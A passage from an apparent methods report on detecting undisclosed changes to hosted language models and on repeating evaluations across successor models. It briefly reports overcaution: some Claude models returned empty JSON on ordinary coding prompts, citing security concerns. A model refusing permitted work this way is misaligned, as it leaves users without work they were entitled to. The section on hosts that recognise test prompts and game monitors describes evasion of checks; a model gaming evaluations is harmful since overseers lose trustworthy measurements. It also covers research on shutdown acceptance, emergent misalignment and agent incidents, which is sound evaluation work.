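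Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but this explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, and none of the three were detected on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven hosts had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Public weights therefore do little to guarantee a stable service.

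In most cases, nobody outside the hosts knows what happened. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case at Chutes, another host, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

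### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. They call these "border inputs". The reason they work is visible in the formula for the probability of the leading token when there are two candidates:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

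Here g is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores and T is the temperature. The table shows what happens when a small update widens the gap by 0.02.

| Prompt | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied: gap grows from 0 to 0.02 | 50.0% to 50.5% | 50% to 88% |
| Clear favourite: gap grows from 2.00 to 2.02 | 88.1% to 88.3% | 100% to 100% |

A low temperature magnifies differences between tokens with nearly equal probabilities and hides differences elsewhere. At temperature 0, rounding and changes in batch size make the model alternate between tied tokens.

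To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer occurs. A later check needs only three answers per prompt. If the model has changed, a prompt that used to produce two different tokens will often produce just one.

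Three answers to one prompt would be a weak test, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree a quarter of the time even when the endpoint hasn't changed. But the chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

On altered versions of nine open models, the method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that needed only text, a temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.88 and cost $67. The log-probability method was more accurate than both, so it is the better choice wherever the host supports it.

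The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. The method is harder to use with reasoning models, because the first token they generate belongs to the reasoning. Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of two gpt-oss models, so the method couldn't be used on them there. Border inputs are also specific to a model, so an evaluator has to search again for each new model.

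In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, which avoids the search and still works after a change. The method accumulates evidence in e-values, a type of statistic suited to data that arrive continuously. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the chance that the accumulated value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

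### Fixed panels of questions

The methods above can show that something has changed, but not whether answers have become worse. Scoring answers to a fixed set of questions measures this directly, but is much less sensitive.

In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026), the developer NinjaHawk describes LiveNerf, a project that looks for declines in Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk asked the model 2,336 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions four times each. The model answered about 97% of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so a slight change in the model would be unlikely to affect those results. The final test uses 78 questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. LiveNerf asks them daily through a fixed version of Claude Code.

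| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | Baseline |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

Neither change is distinguishable from chance. The smallest change the panel can reliably detect over ten days is about 6.6 points. The 90% interval for the last period runs from −4.5 to +1.5 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three.

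The panel contains only unstable questions, so a drop on the panel doesn't imply an equal drop on the full benchmark. If a change affected these 78 questions and none of the other 2,258, a drop of 6.6 points on the panel would lower the full benchmark score by only about 0.2 points. But the panel could miss a fault that mainly affected easy questions.

NinjaHawk also tested the panel on known changes. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced accuracy by 8.3 ± 4.5 points and output tokens by 62%. Lowering it to medium reduced them by 4.2 ± 3.9 points and 26%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 reduced accuracy by 3.8 ± 6.3 points, so accuracy on the panel didn't reliably distinguish the two models, although Opus 5 wrote about 23% fewer tokens. Answer length was more sensitive than accuracy to all three changes, and recording it costs nothing extra. In the daily runs, the median answer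 length stayed between 588 and 606 tokens.

Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently also tends to select badly written ones. An audit of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged and documented the problems, because removing questions partway through would have changed the measurement.

**Panels for dispositions**

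In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan measures models' tendencies rather than their ability. Thirty questions test whether a model turns down resources and powers that its task doesn't require, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six phrasings. A further 35 test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

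Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It depends heavily on the model and the subject:

| Questions | Model | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | About 3 points |
| Self-interest | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Self-interest | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 to 11 points |
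| Accepting oversight | Both | 5 to 11 points |
| Harmful requests | Both | 11 to 23 points |

The last row matters most for the fraud test. With 35 questions, the panel would probably miss a ten-point drop in a model's refusal rate. More questions would help, but a better grader would make little difference, because most of the noise comes from the tested models' own randomness.

To check that the panels detect real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning on was within three points of that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower, so a panel run only with reasoning on would not have detected a considerable change.

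An average over many subjects can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, seven dispositions together shifted by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan ran both models on rented servers and didn't test updates by commercial hosts. Even on the rented servers, an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points from one server to another, although these differences weren't significant after he excluded replies based on a misreading of the question. Evaluators of hosted models can't choose the server, so they should expect at least as much variation.

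### What an alarm or a quiet monitor means for the evaluation

A detected change may not affect the result the evaluator cares about. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on HumanEval programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints wrote very different code but scored about the same, often because both failed nearly every problem. The most sensitive methods will flag many changes that don't affect the result, since one step of fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a refusal rate noticeably. A detected change is therefore a reason to rerun the evaluation, which is the only way to learn whether the old result still holds.

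The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. A monitor that sends "x" and reads one token checks very little of the service. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a host could shorten answers without affecting the first token, but consider such changes rare. That seems too optimistic for hosted models, where output limits, tool-call parsers and safety filters can change without affecting the reply to "x". If a host added a filter for fraudulent requests, the fraud test's refusal rate could rise sharply without the monitor detecting any change.

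Small monitors also miss faults that affect few requests. If each request was routed independently, a daily check of 15 requests would have reached a faulty server on only 11% of days at the initial rate of Anthropic's routing error.

A report of "no change detected" should therefore include the test's prompts, settings and dates, and the smallest change the test could have detected. For the fraud test, running a small fixed set of fraudulent requests with the evaluation's own settings would cover much of what "x" leaves out.

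### Hosts that recognise the test

All of these methods rely on the host treating test requests like any others. A host could easily recognise an hourly request for one token in reply to "x", with log probabilities switched on. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest host could send such requests to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one. The host could also mix several models to make the substitution harder to detect. The paper's test sends each prompt only once and uses prompts that resemble ordinary users' questions.

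A host can also adapt to a test without rerouting anything. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a host that tunes an updated model until it gives the old answers to the known test prompts. They recommend keeping a public set of prompts that others can use to repeat the check and a private set that changes over time. If only the answers to the private prompts change, the host may have adapted to the public set.

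They also suggest spreading the requests over different accounts, addresses and regions. This makes the tests harder to spot, but hosts sometimes serve different configurations to different users. An evaluator who uses several accounts needs a separate baseline for each, or she may mistake a difference between accounts for a change over time.

Chauvin and colleagues think cheating would be risky for a host, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the host's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A host can also obstruct a test through a change that doesn't target it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. This blocked one-token requests there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

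Tests can also flag honest hosts. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that a host's system prompt can change a model's text so much that a text-based test falsely indicates a different model. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools the model calls in set situations, again using MMD. This test is better for identifying the model. But a system prompt can also change an evaluation's results, so the text-based result still matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the service is the same.

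If a host knows the test prompts and wants to hide a change, comparing its answers can't prove that the model is the same. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss cryptographic attestation as an alternative. The host runs the model in a protected area of its hardware, which signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and software. Any change to either produces a different attestation report, which the evaluator can check without seeing the weights. This requires the host's cooperation and an honest initial setup, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale doesn't exist yet. Even harmless software updates would produce a new report, so the evaluator would still have to decide which changes justify rerunning the evaluation.

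## Repeating an evaluation on a successor or another vendor's model

When a vendor replaces a retired model, the evaluator needs to know whether her finding applies only to the old model or to a wider class that includes its successor and perhaps other vendors' models. She already knows the weights have changed, so she doesn't need a monitor to detect that.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published the best-known comparison of two versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

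All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100% and always answering "no" would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. Even when the March version of GPT-4 listed every divisor it should try, it didn't carry out the divisions.

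Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If its results on the primes were the same as before, the new scores break down as follows:

| GPT-4 version | Primes called prime | Composites called prime | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 29.6% | 68.0 points | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.2 points | 51.1% |

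The difference measures how well a model separates the two kinds of number, whatever its default answer. Guessing gives a difference of about zero. On this set the March version did much better than guessing, so the change of default doesn't explain the whole drop. The two tests may have given different results because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, so that the last digit couldn't reveal the answer. If the later test included even numbers and multiples of five, the March version could have identified many composites without testing for primality.

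A drop on a balanced test still doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer on the first test shrank from 821 characters to about four. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that eliciting the same capability required slightly different prompts. An evaluator could check whether the ability remains by asking the model for the remainder of each division before its verdict.

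The fraud test has the same weakness as the all-prime test, because a successor that refuses everything would score 100%. The evaluator should therefore add legitimate requests, such as how to report a forged invoice, and compare the refusal rates for fraudulent and legitimate requests.

### Successors in the startup-funding audit

Facchini paired each of the four models in his 2025 audit with the successor its vendor offered in September 2026. He reran GPT-4.1 on the same day as its successor. For the other three pairs, he used year-old figures for the earlier model.

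| Original and successor | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 to 24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 to 21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 to 75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 to 19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

Every successor favoured founders from elite universities, as its predecessor had. The size of this premium can grow in one unit and shrink in another. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled when measured as Cohen's d, because the new model's amounts varied much less (their standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000). OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros, while its Cohen's d fell slightly. An evaluator who sets an equivalence margin for a successor therefore has to state its unit, and should choose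 the unit that matters for the decision.

A joint test of all nine effects found that the successor differed from the original in each pair. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after Facchini corrected for all 36 comparisons (p = 0.036). DeepSeek's bias also took a different form:

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of funding for elite founders | 6.8 points | 33.5 points |
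| Extra amount for elite founders who received funding | €30,435 | €9,403 |

An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds, although the overall gap more than doubled. That comparison is also hard to interpret because the new model funded a different mix of founders.

Comparing a successor with a year-old result can distort the difference between the models. GPT-4.1's own premium fell by about €4,000 in the year between runs, so if Facchini had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the 2025 figure, the increase would have looked like about €8,000 instead of €12,000. Even the same-day increase wasn't significant after correction, so the safest conclusion for this pair is that the premium's direction stayed the same.

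A provider can also switch an evaluator to a successor model without being asked. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten days later, Facchini tested Gemini 3.8 Flash by name and measured an elite premium of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash in September.

### Six models and six pitches

The October 2026 runs tested whether the bias was limited to one startup. Six models from five vendors judged the original language-learning pitch and five others, from logistics software to health technology. The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

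Facchini treats anything from 32 to 34 as a fair count, because one of GPT-5.6 Sol's combinations failed with a corrected p-value of 0.051 and another passed with 0.045. The estimate was negative in only one combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with a climate-technology pitch, and at −0.01 it was indistinguishable from zero.

Whether the exceptions all fall in one model depends on the outcome measured. The count of 33 uses the average amount offered to all founders, counting unfunded founders as zero. Facchini's analysis plan had specified the amount among funded founders. On that measure 33 combinations also passed, but one of the exceptions was DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the health-technology pitch, because that model's preference appears mainly in whether it funds a founder.

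The average premium over the six pitches ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude Fable 5.1, and within each of the other five models the premium differed between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. The audit therefore supports a claim about the direction of the bias in current models, but not a single figure for its size.

Facchini suggests that the models share the bias because vendors train on similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite graduates. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it. The common result may also come partly from the test itself, because all six models received the same sparse founder profile. A profile that included work experience might produce a smaller premium in every model.

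### Moral judgements across versions

Naser (2026) also found changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models, according to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan notes that Naser doesn't report the smallest change the measurement can detect, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are real.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trust-related benchmarks, with three prompt templates each. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than the researchers estimated they would without drift, and this held when they left out any one benchmark or model line. They advise against applying a trust score to a later checkpoint without measuring it again. They didn't test larger models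 or closed APIs.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a psychological survey and found that they differed from one another and from a representative human sample in the moral foundations they relied on, such as care or loyalty. The differences grew as models became more capable, so a moral profile measured on one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

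### New output formats

A successor can also fail a test because it presents a correct answer differently. In Chen and colleagues' programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted any extra text as a failure. In the paper's first version, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct. They later rescored the answers with the extra text removed, and the June version did far better.

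*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) found similar changes in seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, after running 25 programming prompts three to five times each. Login and database code stayed stable, but the output varied on tasks that required JSON. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. When a prompt left out some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON, citing security concerns.

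The study shows what kinds of change to look for but is too small to show how common they are. Chishti and colleagues copied the prompts into Claude's web interface by hand, so hidden instructions there could have affected the results. They also report that one of Sonnet 4's database functions passed on one day and failed the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. With so few runs, the difference could equally be ordinary variation.

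An evaluator can separate format from ability by scoring each answer twice, once by the original strict rule and once after removing any extra text or formatting around the answer. A deployer whose software can't read the new format still has a problem, but changing the parser may fix it.

### A safety finding that held

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents in which AI agents had caused harm, including the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It ran 108 replications on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many of the incidents recurred, so the weaknesses aren't limited to the models that caused the original harm. Testing one model cost between $0.54 and $47.

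The study counts an incident as reproduced for a model if at least one session causes harm, and each model usually had three sessions. This can show that a model is able to repeat an incident, but it is a poor way to compare models. If a model causes harm in 20% of sessions, the chance of seeing harm in three sessions is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so two models with that rate would get different results half the time. Three harmless sessions are also weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a harm rate of up to 63%.

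### A bias that changed form

Yes-no bias, the tendency to give the same answer to two opposite questions, transferred less well. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported the bias in 2025. It matters for safety because many tests ask a model whether an action is acceptable and record only "yes" or "no". Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the bias, using the same 18 dilemmas.

He also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and varied which one stood for agreement. If a model still tends to agree with whatever the question proposes, it favours the affirmative verdict regardless of the word used for it. In the table, a negative contrast means a pull toward "no", and the largest possible pull is 1.

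| Model | Yes/no contrast | Pull toward the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, two configurations | +0.07 and +0.12 | +0.26 and +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | +0.42 |

All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed some bias, but its direction and form differed. Sonnet 4.5's strong bias toward "no" didn't carry over to Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the conventional test, since its contrast of −0.08 could be due to chance, yet it had the strongest bias toward the affirmative verdict of any model. When the answers are "yes" and "no", a bias toward the word "no" can cancel out a bias toward agreement. Luna's bias toward agreement reappeared with other labels at every reasoning level, so it wasn't specific to the letters A and B.

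An evaluator who ran only the original test on Luna would have reported that the bias was gone. A failed replication on a new model can mean either that the behaviour is absent or that the test no longer detects it.

The choice of task can make a similar difference. Kaplan summarises research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first found this after training models to write insecure code. When Dickson (2025) repeated the experiment with nine open models, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.68%, against 0.07% without the training, and the rate after training doubled when the request asked for a structured format. Qwen 2.5 models largely resisted the insecure code, but a later study made one of them misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. The insecure-code result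 alone would therefore have been poor evidence that Qwen 2.5 was immune to emergent misalignment.

### What changes along with the model

Vendors sell models in tiers, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and an evaluator who compares models from different tiers can mistake the effect of size for progress between generations. Joshi's chess study had this problem, and Chishti and colleagues also compared small Haiku models with large Opus ones. If the vendor still serves two tiers of both generations, an evaluator can test all four models and see whether the change appears in both tiers.

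Repeating an evaluation on another model may also mean changing the host. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, accessed seven of them without using the developer's own API. These include the models at both ends of the ranking, Kimi K2.6 (through Fireworks) and Mistral Large (through OpenRouter). Their positions could partly reflect the hosts' default settings.

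**Reasoning effort.** *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models' moral verdicts with reasoning on and off, taking the majority of three answers each time. The verdict changed in 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6% for GPT-5.5, but only 1% for Claude and Gemini. Some of these changes may be noise, because a majority of three answers can flip by chance. Facchini's models also ran at different reasoning levels. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had reasoning off, Claude Fable 5.1 ran at low effort, and Gemini used default reasoning that users can't disable. This could explain some of the differences in their elite premiums, but not all of them, since the two models with reasoning off had premiums of 0.34 and 0.77 on the same day.

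A prompt tuned on the original model gives that model an advantage. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a prompt's structure mattered more than its wording. Small edits to a dilemma had little effect on whom models blamed, but asking for the verdict before or after the explanation changed it systematically, mostly in borderline cases. One solution is to run the new model with both the original prompt and a version tuned for it on separate practice items, with the same number of attempts that the first model received. If the finding appears only with the original prompt, the evaluator shouldn't attribute it to the model alone.

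Scoring both models with the same fixed judge removes the effect of judge updates, but the judge may still classify one model's responses more accurately than the other's. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of fraudulent requests. The old model's refusals read "I can't help with that", and the judge detects 95% of them. The new model offers a harmless alternative without stating that it is refusing, and the judge detects only 75% of its refusals. If the judge never mistakes compliance for refusal, the measured refusal rates are 76% and 60%.

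Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same on both sides. That assumption is reasonable for a small update to one model but much less so for a model from another vendor with its own style. The evaluator should have people grade a sample of each model's answers, then calculate the judge's error rate for each model. A second judge from another vendor also helps. Huang's two judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, but their task was easy because they only had to record which option the model had chosen.

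### How many models a claim about a class needs

One model is enough to show that a behaviour can occur in current models, or to refute a claim that it occurs in all of them if that model is a clear exception. Most claims, however, are that a behaviour is typical of a class of models. For such a claim, each model counts as one observation, however many requests it answered. Huang's 1.35 million requests make the estimate for each model more precise, but they cover only ten models and, in each comparison, at most 18 dilemmas.

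If k independent models, drawn at random from a class, all show an effect, the 95% lower limit on the share of the class that shows it is:

share = 0.05^(1/k)

| Models tested, all showing the effect | Lower limit on the share of the class |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

At least five models are therefore needed to support the claim that most of a class shows an effect, or eight if one of them is an exception. In Facchini's October audit, five of six models showed the elite premium with every pitch. Taken alone, that result is compatible with as few as 42% of such models showing the premium that consistently. The audit's 36 combinations come from measuring each model six times, so the sample for this claim is still six models.

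Evaluators also rarely have independent models. A successor often shares training data, methods and staff with its predecessor, so a second positive result from the same vendor adds less than the first. If a test includes n models, with m from each vendor, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same vendor, the number of independent models it is worth is about:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

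If results from the same vendor's models have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, ten models, two from each of five vendors, are equivalent to 6.7 independent models. Adding two more from each vendor doubles the number of models but raises the equivalent only to 8. If ρ is 1, the original ten are equivalent to five. Facchini's 16 positive runs came from ten models and five vendors, so they amount to between five and ten independent observations. Even that range may be too high, because the formula treats vendors as independent, while Facchini attributes the bias to vendors training on similar data.

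Nobody knows ρ for most behaviours, and the available models are not a random sample, so these numbers are best read as upper limits on how much evidence a set of models can provide. An evaluator with money for six models will usually learn more from six vendors than from six versions of one vendor's model, unless her claim concerns that vendor's line. A failure on a closely related model can be especially informative. If the fraud instruction works on a model but has no effect on its direct successor, under the same settings and with enough requests, she has little reason to expect it to work on a competitor's model, because even a shared vendor and similar training did not preserve the effect.

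## Recording the result and deciding when to run it again

Anyone who tests transfer later can compare the new run only with what the evaluator saved from the first one. Facchini had kept his prompts from 2025 but not the model names in the responses, so he looked for other evidence in the vendors' billing records. For three of his four models, the billed token totals agreed with his records to within a few percent. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back to September 2025, so he couldn't do this check for GPT-4.1, the only model he could still rerun under its old name.

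### The record

| What to save | What it lets a later tester do |
|---|---|
| Model name requested; model name and any fingerprint returned | See whether the host redirected the request |
| Host, endpoint, access route and, if known, region | Repeat the run through the same route |
| Time of each request | Match the run with change notices and reports of faults |
| Full request, including the API version and every setting | Tell a changed default from a changed model |
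| Prompts exactly as sent, with a hash of the file | Prove that the wording is the same |
| Test items, scoring code, and the judge's name and prompt | Score old and new answers by the same rule |
| Raw responses and stop reasons | Correct scoring errors and try other measures |
| Token counts, including reasoning | Notice a change in reasoning effort or output limits |
| Failed requests, retries and error messages | Apply the same treatment of failures |
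| For a reference deployment: weight revision, engine version, precision, hardware and launch command | Rebuild the same copy |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. An evaluator who wants to keep her prompts private can publish the hash of her prompt file and later prove that she used the same file. The launch settings that Artificial Analysis publishes for its reference deployments are a good example for the last row.

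The API version is easy to overlook. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed temperature and two other sampling settings from the API version dated October 21, 2026, which now rejects requests that include them. Earlier versions still accept them for older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. A script could therefore stop working after a routine software update even though the model is the same.

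Raw responses are worth keeping after a script has extracted the answers. In Facchini's audit, 251 of 248,400 responses broke the required one-line format. In one model's run, these responses clustered in certain founder groups and at certain hours, and dropping them would have overstated that model's preference for elite universities. Because he had the full text, he could recover every decision with one fixed rule.

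### Joshi's four-part index

The full record is too long to attach to every claim. A shorter alternative is Joshi's index, which gives the model name, serving period, instrument and configuration. The example below shows the index for his replication of the chess finding with the original setup.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | gemini-3.1-flash-lite; no record of the version it resolved to |
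| Serving period | One day in 2026; the paper omits the date |
| Instrument | Regent Chess against a fixed rule-based opponent; 100 games, half with each colour; OpenAI-compatible endpoint; move and probabilities in one call; extra clarification of the model's own side; older rules document |
| Configuration | No reasoning setting; temperature and top-p sent; output limit of 4,096 tokens |
| Result | Worse than guessing by 0.0530 (0.0329 to 0.0714); 94 games contributed scores; 1,212 of 1,682 answers usable |

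The first two entries have gaps. Joshi left out the times of his runs to preserve anonymity, so readers can't compare them with Google's change log. He checked the resolved version only for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says he can't show what the other two Gemini names resolved to. The version he recorded was just "3.0", so evaluators should save such strings exactly as returned but not assume they identify the weights.

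The record should list the host separately. Joshi counts the connection as part of the instrument. This works when one company both trains and serves the model, but it could hide a change of host for an open-weight model.

### What hosts and vendors disclose

Some parts of the record depend on what companies disclose. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access of nine vendors and seven hosts. Only one host, Together AI, stated the numerical precision of each deployment. It listed a 4-bit format for gpt-oss-120b, for example, while Groq offered the same model without stating a precision. When a company doesn't disclose a detail, the evaluator should write "not disclosed" and the date, so that readers don't mistake the gap for an oversight.

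Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can request the same version later, although she still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

All nine vendors offer versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. Seven publish numerical safety results. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request is the one described in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't connect these names.

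Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures in the report are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence. The counts show what an outsider could find, so a company with poor public documentation may still keep good records internally.

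Terms of service can also hinder replication. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors restrict or might be able to restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it directly. The other five have clauses about competing products that a vendor could try to apply to benchmarking. Together AI, the host that disclosed its precision, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

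### Notice periods and snapshot promises

Facchini coded 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of five vendors and Together AI, as they stood on October 29, 2026. The table combines his findings with the companies' own pages.

| Company | Minimum notice for ordinary models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
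| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: documents give only the removal date |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but gave no reason for using one with GPT-4.1. It gave GPT-5 the full six months, from June 11 to December 11, 2026.

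Google's redirects can take effect much faster. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash 56 days later. The redirect first appears in the change log on the day it took effect. Results for the older model were out of date from that day, even though requests under its name still worked.

None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to one. Companies make such promises in documentation, which they can rewrite. Around autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice in *Model Deprecations*. It gave 76 days' notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025 and now promises only 60.

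Anthropic's description of snapshots has changed too. In autumn 2025, its *Choosing a model* page described snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms". Anthropic now says that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a model ID starts to behave differently. Facchini reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. An evaluator who relies on a provider's promise should save a dated copy of it.

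A provider can also restrict a model to people who have already used it, as Google has done with the Gemini 2.5 models since September 18, 2026. The original evaluator may therefore be able to repeat her test when an independent researcher can't. On December 1, Google announced further deprecations and automatic routing involving these models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

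### Yearly audits and triggered reruns

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which Facchini uses as his main example, a bias audit of an automated hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year. The city has applied the law since July 2023. A fixed interval is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on vendors announcing their changes, but a year is long compared with how often hosted models change.

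An employer might have audited a hiring tool that used one of Facchini's four models on September 14, 2025, the day of his first run. By June 1, 2026, the service he had used no longer offered three of the four, with at least three and a half months of the audit's year left. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available a year later, but its pattern of biases had changed.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints serving mostly open-weight models and found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has a 58% chance of changing within a year and a 19% chance within three months. Many of these changes wouldn't affect the result of a bias audit, so a change doesn't necessarily invalidate a yearly audit.

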